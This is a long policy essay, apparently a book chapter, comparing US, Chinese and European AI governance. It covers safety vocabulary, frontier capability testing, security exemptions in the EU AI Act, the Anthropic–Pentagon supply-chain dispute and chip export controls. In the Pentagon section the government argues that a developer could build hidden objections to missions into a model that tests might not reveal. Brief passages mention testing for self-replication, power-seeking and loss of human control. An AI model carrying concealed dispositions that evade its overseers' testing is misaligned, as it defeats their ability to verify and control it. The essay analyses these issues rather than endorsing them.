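If the Chinese and American governments mean different things by safety, they may agree on a text and still agree on nothing. This is roughly what Guo and Zhang claim, in the study whose word counts appeared at the start. They also built a network for each jurisdiction from policy texts of 2023 to 2025, linking terms that appear in the same 15-word window. The links depend mainly on a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

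NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. Two words score 0 if they appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

*Anquan* and "stability" show how the scoring works. Guo and Zhang's figures imply that there are about 6,200 windows in the Chinese texts. *Anquan* appears in 2,294 of them (37%), but in 128 of the 135 windows that contain "stability" (95%). The two words therefore appear together about 2.6 times as often as expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.242.

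They also measured each term's degree centrality, which is the share of the other terms in the network that it is linked to. "High risk" scores highest in the EU network at 0.367, "risk" in the American one at 0.388 and *anquan* in the Chinese one at 0.286. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms. On this measure, the highest-scoring terms are "conformity assessment" in the EU network, policy areas such as education and employment in the American one, and terms for generated content and its labels in the Chinese one.

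Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this difference "structural incommensurability" and expect even sincere negotiators to struggle with it.

Guo and Zhang's tables give reasons for doubt. Each network has 50 terms, so *anquan*'s score of 0.286 means it links to 14 of the other 49. "Safety" also links to exactly 14 terms in both the EU and American networks. *Anquan* leads in China only because the other Chinese terms have fewer links. They also describe *anquan* as the bridge between technical and political terms. But on betweenness, the usual measure of how often a term lies on the shortest path between others, *anquan* scores 0.051, about the same as "safety" in the American texts, while "R&D" scores 0.298.

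The link with stability also rests on little evidence. At 15 windows per use, "stability" appears only about nine times. "Evaluation" ranks second, with a score of 0.226 and about seven uses. A few more sentences about testing in one Chinese document could have put "evaluation" first, and the main finding would then have been that China thinks of safety as something to test.

The choice of texts also affects the results. Much of the European material is the AI Act, a product law that repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", so "health" sits close to "safety". The Chinese terms with the highest eigenvector scores are the vocabulary of the labelling rules, and three of them are in the title of those rules. "Safety" appears only 26 times in the American texts, which include President Biden's 2023 executive order, revoked by Trump in January 2025. By March 2026 the White House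 had a new policy framework. Yao and Lin (2026), in *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, quote Trump's adviser David Sacks presenting it as an answer to state laws that could cause America to lose its lead. If lasting institutional habits determine how a government understands AI, American policy should not change this much with one election.

The cross-language comparison is also uneven, because English splits the meaning of *anquan* between "safety" and "security", and Guo and Zhang compared the Chinese word with only one of them. A fairer test would merge the two English words before counting. *Anquan* would probably still have more political neighbours, since Chinese regulators write a lot about social order, but the gap might shrink.

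The argument's biggest leap is from vocabulary to policy. Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry can't be the explanation because the governments are not competing over a single asset. That seems wrong to me, because American and Chinese companies want the same chips, whatever their regulators mean by "safety".

 

Different rules can also address the same dangers. Zhang and colleagues compared TC260's framework with the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier developers. All three cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Guo and Zhang are probably right that negotiators should not take "AI safety" in a joint text at face value, but the governments do seem to share these three concerns.

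### Frontier tests in Chinese laboratories

The best evidence of convergence comes from what laboratories measure. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for developers. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for extra safeguards, while crossing a "red line" can stop a model's release or further development. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. To test for this, the framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, sets of biology questions that Western researchers built. These tests do not depend on core socialist values, and a laboratory in London could run them on the same model and compare scores.

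State bodies have moved less steadily. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in its first safety benchmark in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's update a year later reported only hallucinations, or made-up answers. In February 2026 CAICT overhauled the benchmark and put frontier risks back in.

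Chinese companies test their AI models less than they promise, or at least publish less about it. Seventeen Chinese firms pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release, but a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found published risk results from only three of 13 developers. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without disclosing the results. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Western companies have lapses too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

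Testing for a danger also differs from guarding against it. An evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Chinese developers may be getting more careful. In autumn 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and new limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. But individual companies chose these measures and can reverse them.

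### Sharing tests without sharing politics

Several analysts think that foreigners can work with China on technical AI safety without engaging with the rest of its AI rules. *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) argues that joint research, incident reporting and adversarial testing need no shared laws, and cites American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own reasons and they exchange methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have it. Sheehan says the United States should not copy Chinese regulation, much of which conflicts with free speech.

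Some technical cooperation with China already happens. China nominated a member of the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2026), which endorses no particular policy. Panel members gave technical feedback without having to approve of any country's censorship.

Sceptics doubt that the safety parts of China's AI rules can be neatly separated from the political parts. China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that some of what the Chinese state calls safe is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese systems carry party ideology and security flaws into the countries that adopt them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations accepts that cooperation will be necessary in the long run but sees little willingness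 in China to keep strong commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

McGuire's doubt is a strong objection to a treaty but a much weaker one to exchanging test methods, because a method works whether or not the other side keeps its promises. The objection about ideology is strongest where foreigners would have to approve a whole Chinese system. Zhou Bowen has suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. A foreign regulator that accepted a CAC filing as proof of safety would also be accepting the questions about national heroes, and would learn nothing about bioweapons. It could more easily accept the result of one biology test if its own experts could see the questions and rerun the test. Sharing the questions would still require some care, because a good test for a dangerous skill can show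 a developer how to build that skill into a model.

Someone also has to run the exchange. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China has a similar problem with competing ministries. An American team that wants to compare biology tests would probably do best to work with the Shanghai laboratory. If it wants the results to affect what Chinese companies may release, it will eventually have to deal with the CAC.

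## Security exemptions and surveillance disputes in democracies

Democracies also buy surveillance AI, and their AI rules mostly exempt their own security services. The line between states that use AI for control and states that don't is therefore less clear than speeches about "authoritarian AI" suggest.

### Who has surveillance AI

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) is the best-known count of countries using AI surveillance. Feldstein searched news reports and other public sources for systems such as facial recognition, "safe city" camera networks and policing software, and found them in at least 75 of 176 countries. The share was 51% among advanced democracies, 41% among weaker democracies, 41% among autocracies that hold elections, and 37% among closed autocracies. Differences in wealth probably explain much of the gap.

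A 2022 update raised the total to 97 countries. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) classifies 52 of them as democracies, using the categories of V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems. That is a nearly even split, and the world had about as many autocracies as democracies at the time.

These counts are seriously limited because the index treats a country with face-matching gates at one airport the same as one with cameras on every street, and it doesn't separate lawful uses from abusive ones. The index is still good evidence that buying the technology does not make a state authoritarian. Learning what a government may do with the technology requires reading its laws, starting with their exceptions.

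### What the EU AI Act bans and what it leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one of the strictest general AI laws in the world. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a legal summary, lists the practices the Act prohibits, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and reading emotions at work or school. The list also includes social scoring and live facial recognition by police, which Europeans often associate with China.

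The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments. It applies when someone rates people on their behaviour or character over time and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. A bank can still use a customer's repayment record to decide on a loan. A council would probably break the law if it combined parking fines and neighbours' complaints into a score and refused nursery places to families with low scores.

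The ban on live identification has more holes. Police may not use software to pick people out of a crowd in a public place in real time, except for three purposes:

- finding missing people, or victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, from murder to sabotage

Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* explains that each government decides whether to allow these exceptions and must pass a national law if it does. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If their request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

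The AI Act sets much looser conditions for identifying people in recorded footage than for identifying them live. *The AI Act isn't enough*, from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, calls this distinction arbitrary. The criticism has some merit, because a protester who fears being identified gains little if the police only have to wait until the march is over. But live identification also lets officers stop someone on the spot, so there is some basis for treating it differently.

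Neither ban applies to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts these systems from the whole Act, whatever kind of organisation is involved. A private contractor that runs a system for an intelligence service is therefore exempt too. The Act would not prevent an intelligence service from running a social scoring system for national security purposes.

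artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons for the exclusion, which are that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states and that international law already covers military activity. The treaty does prevent the European Parliament from giving the EU general control of national intelligence services, but it does not settle how wide the exclusion had to be. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments cannot escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when they order phone companies to keep customers' data. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, raises the possibility that a future ruling will bring the Act's exclusion into line with the court's case law.

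The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. That week the European Commission published 135 pages of non-binding guidelines on them, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Identification systems that the Act permits count as "high-risk" and are subject to requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The proposal would leave the bans and the national security exclusion unchanged.

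### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. On the ladder of agreement described earlier, it is a binding rule without verification, because the parties report to one another and no one inspects their compliance.

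Article 3 contains two exceptions for security. It excludes national defence entirely, and it allows parties not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. This condition has some value for members of the Council of Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights can already hear complaints against them, but much less for states outside the jurisdiction of any such court.

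The convention is also less strict about companies. A party must apply it to public authorities, but can deal with private firms through "other appropriate measures" of its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records a declaration in which Ukraine took this option.

The Council of Europe's AI convention will take effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the organisation, have ratified it, Council officials explained when Canada and Japan signed. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later, Albania became the 21st signatory, and the Dutch Treaty Database still showed no date of entry into force for the EU. The United States signed in 2024, but is not bound by the convention's terms without ratification. China took no part in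 the negotiations and can join only once the convention is in force.

Even a treaty negotiated mostly by democracies, on a subject where they claim to agree, had to exclude defence and make its coverage of national security nearly optional.

### One face-matching system, three users

Suppose a company sells the same face-matching system to a supermarket, a city police force and an intelligence service in one EU country. Each organization points a camera at an entrance that 20,000 people use in a day and compares their faces with a watchlist of 500, making ten million comparisons. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, each organization will get about ten false alarms a day. Different laws apply to the three organizations, even though their software and error rates are the same.

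The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement, so it doesn't stop a supermarket from using face recognition to spot known shoplifters, but data protection law probably does. A face template counts as sensitive data, and a shop normally needs explicit consent or a specific legal basis to process it. A customer entering the shop provides neither. In 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a system of this kind.

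The police can't use the system to look for shoplifters in a public square either, because shoplifting is not on the list of serious crimes. They can look for a kidnapped child or a murder suspect if national law allows it and a judge agrees. They could also search the recording for a suspect the next day, under the looser rules for recorded footage. The police may question someone the software wrongly identifies, but in principle there will be a record of who authorised the search and why.

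An intelligence service can use AI to fill a watchlist with people it considers extremists. If it does so purely for national security, the EU's AI Act does not apply, and its government would not have to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention either. National intelligence law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, and some countries supervise their services fairly closely. But people on the list will probably never learn that they are on it, which makes it very hard for them to complain.

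The result is strange because the service that could put someone under long-term surveillance has the most freedom to install the system, while the shop, which can do little more than throw somebody out, has the least.

The boundary between police and intelligence work is also hard to draw in practice. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, gives the example of using facial recognition to find a terrorism suspect at a large gathering. That could be law enforcement or national security, and a police force might call it national security to avoid the limits on live identification. The word "exclusively" should prevent some of this, because the Act covers any system that also serves ordinary policing, but someone has to discover that second use before the Act can be enforced.

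### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. In its best-known dispute over military AI, the limits came from a supplier's contract.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

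That autumn the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, three days to accept. Otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might instead treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

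Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon's case is about who should be accountable for military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor a soldier can appeal against a company's usage policy. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told the department in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Having to make such a call would be a problem during a missile attack. The department also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over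 Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The government first suggested that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it through a back door. It later retreated from this claim and relied on the better argument that Anthropic, which trains each new version, could build any objections it has to certain missions into the next release. Tests might not reveal them, because nobody can fully inspect a model. In court, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

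Anthropic replied that a "lawful" use standard protects people only as far as the law does. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers with few legal limits. People once had to read through such data, but a capable model can combine it into a profile of almost anyone. Amodei argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, Anthropic made the technical argument that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. As the manufacturer, it has some standing to say what its product can't safely do.

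Anthropic also had good answers about the supposed danger. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a security risk, but did not dispute the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. A trial court in California ruled first, followed by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

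| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement rule | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
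| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The wording explains a lot, because a company that openly states its conditions is hard to describe as an adversary plotting subversion, while "any person" who might "manipulate" a product is a much wider category. The Washington majority held that motive was irrelevant, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", in a list beside words like "sabotage", had to mean something deceptive. She warned that, on the majority's reading, the next supplier could face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

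Henderson's worry seems justified. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests and replaces them with new versions. If that counts as a risk of manipulation, the law could apply to all of these companies, and the main protection left is that the secretary must find the exclusion necessary and lesser measures unavailable. The majority could fairly answer that Congress wrote "any person" in this law when it could have written "adversary", as it had in the older one.

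The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the different statutes don't explain that disagreement. The Washington majority relied on timing, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years but the Pentagon acted only when contract negotiations failed, according to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The California court relied on the government's own papers. In a four-page memo that was the main justification for the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

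The refusal clearly started the dispute, so the majority is probably right about that. But the view that speech played no part is hard to reconcile with a memo that lists press criticism among its reasons. People also don't usually expect to sign a contract within days with someone they consider a saboteur.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the records of Congress point to a narrower law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several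 panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until a court decides otherwise.

### Standing to ask for limits abroad

These exemptions may weaken democracies' standing to ask for limits elsewhere, but the hypocrisy itself may not matter very much. Governments that depend on surveillance would keep it even if every critic had a clean record, and there is little direct evidence that a European exemption has changed another government's policy.

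The wording of the exemptions may do more damage. Chinese authorities already describe their surveillance in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. If China joined the Council of Europe's convention, it could claim the national security exception for the whole system. The other parties could reply that the system violates human rights law, but China already rejects that claim and would presumably continue to do so. Democracies that wanted a stricter clause for China would have to accept it for their own security services.

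In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth objected to a supplier holding a veto, though he called the company's concerns "understandable", according to its undisputed account of the February meeting. A government that objects to this from an American company is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. However, Anthropic's terms restrained only the United States, whereas a treaty would also restrain its rivals. A government might sensibly reject such terms but accept a treaty if it could check that its rivals were complying.

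The usual reply to the charge of double standards is that democracies have courts, elections and a free press, and this reply has a lot of merit. Anthropic publicly refused its own government, sued it, obtained an internal government memo and won in one court. Two civil liberties groups filed a brief in its support (ACLU and CDT, 2026). So did employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges. It is very hard to imagine a Chinese supplier doing this to the Ministry of Public Security, and people whom the police flagged in Xinjiang had no such recourse.

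But these checks are weakest where the exemptions apply. Courts can't review a programme that nobody knows about, and judges tend to defer to the military even when a programme is public. When the Washington court refused in April 2026 to suspend the designation, it stressed that it was reluctant to manage the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict". The company's protest also depended on unusual circumstances, since a supplier with fewer other customers might have signed.

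The checks also mainly protect a country's own people. Anthropic's restriction covered mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence. Someone in Shanghai or Nairobi can't vote in an American election and usually has little hope of suing an American intelligence agency. Democracies can reasonably tell their own citizens that their surveillance is different from China's, but foreign governments have less reason to be reassured, because the democracies' intelligence agencies are free to watch foreigners.

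## Export controls on surveillance firms and AI chips

Foreign governments cannot inspect a police database in Xinjiang, but those whose companies make parts for surveillance systems can stop the companies from selling them. The United States began using its export laws against China's main surveillance firms in 2019 and has since extended them to most advanced AI chips. Its stated reasons have shifted from human rights to military power.

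### How dual-use controls work

An American exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods, software and know-how. Its entries are based on technical specifications, so a chip is listed if it can do more than a certain number of calculations a second, whoever the buyer is. Whether the exporter then needs a licence depends on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the system, judges some applications case by case and reviews others under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses almost all of them.

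Other rules depend on the buyer or the intended use. End-use rules require a licence for even an ordinary item if the exporter knows that it will help to build a missile, for example. Supplying most American goods to a foreign organisation on the Entity List also requires a licence. BIS can add an organisation to the list if it has specific grounds to think that the organisation acts against American national security or foreign policy, and "foreign policy" includes human rights. A listed firm can still sell its own products unless another law prevents it, but it loses easy access to American parts. The United States also claims control over many foreign goods made with American technology, including nearly all the advanced AI chips produced in Taiwan.

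Many other countries have similar systems and coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. The arrangement is voluntary, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. Additions to the common lists need consensus, so Russia, a member, can block them. China is not a member. The chip controls described below therefore began as American decisions. The United States then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to match them because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment.

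Surveillance technology doesn't fit this system well. In 2013, Wassenaar's members added some hacking tools and equipment for monitoring internet traffic to the control lists, but ordinary face-matching software is mostly not on them. A control list has to define items by measurable properties, and no measurable property of the software shows how it will be used. A government that objects to what the police do with it therefore mostly has to restrict who can buy it.

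### The Xinjiang listings

In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Twenty were police and other government bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition firm iFlyTek. BIS listed them on human rights grounds, accusing all 28 of taking part in the repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

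The announcement came three days before trade talks in Washington. American officials said the two were unrelated, and the talks produced an outline deal that week.

A later case shows that the United States will trade a human rights listing for cooperation on another issue. In 2020, BIS listed a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, also over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, when China agreed to act against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl, although nobody claimed that human rights in Xinjiang had improved.

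### Controlling chips by speed

On 7 October 2022, BIS moved from naming firms to controlling whole classes of chips and the machines that make them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its main reason was now military. BIS said China used such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and to speed up military decisions. It also mentioned human rights abuses, but the rules applied equally to Chinese universities, hospitals and police.

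These rules depend heavily on where BIS sets the thresholds. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

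TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, far above the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It does 148 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower threshold of 2,400 that applies to chips of its type. But the H20 reads from memory faster than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model. Because BIS had limited processing power, which matters most for training models, Nvidia could still legally sell China a chip that was good for running them.

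In December 2024, BIS widened the controls again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, it issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country and to export the weights of some closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

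### Bargaining over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. According to Nvidia, officials feared the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration reversed itself, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, which does not appear to address the security concern behind the April requirement.

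In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, closing a loophole that let a listed firm buy through a subsidiary. China responded with much broader controls on rare earths. The two governments then suspended their measures as part of a trade truce, with the US suspending its rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Some of the conditions were commercial. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number sold for use in the United States, and they could not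 delay orders from American customers. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent prohibited parties, which would include the firms listed over Xinjiang, from using the chips remotely. The conditions did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can use an American chip without importing it, by renting time on one in Malaysia. BIS already required a licence to ship chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch, as it reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But many lawyers and legislators thought the controls did not apply if a Singaporean company owned the chips and a Chinese company only rented them.

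The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power from South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed. Days later BIS issued new rules, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the first policy response to the scandal.

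According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H100 chips at 15,800 each. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips with the same arithmetic speed to train its V3 model in 2024, almost three times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

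The rules also require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, but exempt American-owned buyers. They formally abolish most of the January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights, so the weights of powerful American models no longer have an export control of their own.

BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that rented computing should not be used to get around existing limits on sensitive technology. The announcement doesn't mention Xinjiang, surveillance or human rights. Unusually, it credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just complained that Lutnick's department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited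 to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China, though the database covered only 10–20% of the world total. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so some of the gap would exist without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, provides better evidence. He had little reason to make American policy look effective, but he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

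China can partly replace restricted chips with its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions at the time. The controls on chipmaking machines seem to matter more here than those on finished chips, because a factory that can't buy the best machines struggles to raise output for years. But the controls on finished chips gave Huawei customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and in 2025 Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

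In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reports a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, which remains the best chip China can buy with a licence. He thinks China is trying to build its own chip industry and is "probably many years behind". Bessent is defending his government's policy, so his estimate of China's lag deserves some doubt, but he is unlikely to have invented the lack of orders, which is awkward for an American official to admit. If Chinese leaders would rather go without good American chips than depend on them, offers to sell more will get Washington less than they once did.

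Nobody has a good count of the AI chips smuggled into China. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Even the median would be a sizeable share of what Huawei could make in a year. The range is wide because analysts have to rely on court cases, online sellers and irregularities in customs data, and successful smuggling leaves little such evidence.

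There is much less evidence that these measures have reduced surveillance. Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. iFlyTek, as described earlier, now sells language models to the criminal justice system. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlyTek had been renting Nvidia chips it could not buy, and that SenseTime had bought chips through subsidiaries. BIS tried to close these two loopholes in 2025 and 2026, but it suspended the rule on subsidiaries within weeks. The listings may still have raised costs or slowed some products, and the firms might have grown faster without them.

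Chip controls were always unlikely to limit facial recognition much, because it needs little computing power. A typical system turns each face into 512 numbers. Comparing one face with those of 30 million people, the number in the Heilongjiang police contract, takes about 15 billion multiplications, which a good gaming card can do in well under a second. Turning video from thousands of cameras into those numbers takes more computing power, but cheap Chinese chips can do it. The controls have more effect on large language models, so they may slow the newer systems that read and censor what people write, but the police can still use a model that a company has already trained for something else.

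A government that wanted to hinder repression in Xinjiang would probably do more by enforcing the listings against subsidiaries, camera parts and software than by denying Chinese AI laboratories another generation of chips.

### China's reply: "peaceful uses"

China argues that the United States uses security as an excuse to stop other countries from developing. It has made this argument at the UN General Assembly since 2021 through a resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology. In Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning says the latest text calls for balancing development with security and for a stronger UN role, upholds developing countries' right to use technology peacefully, and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations.

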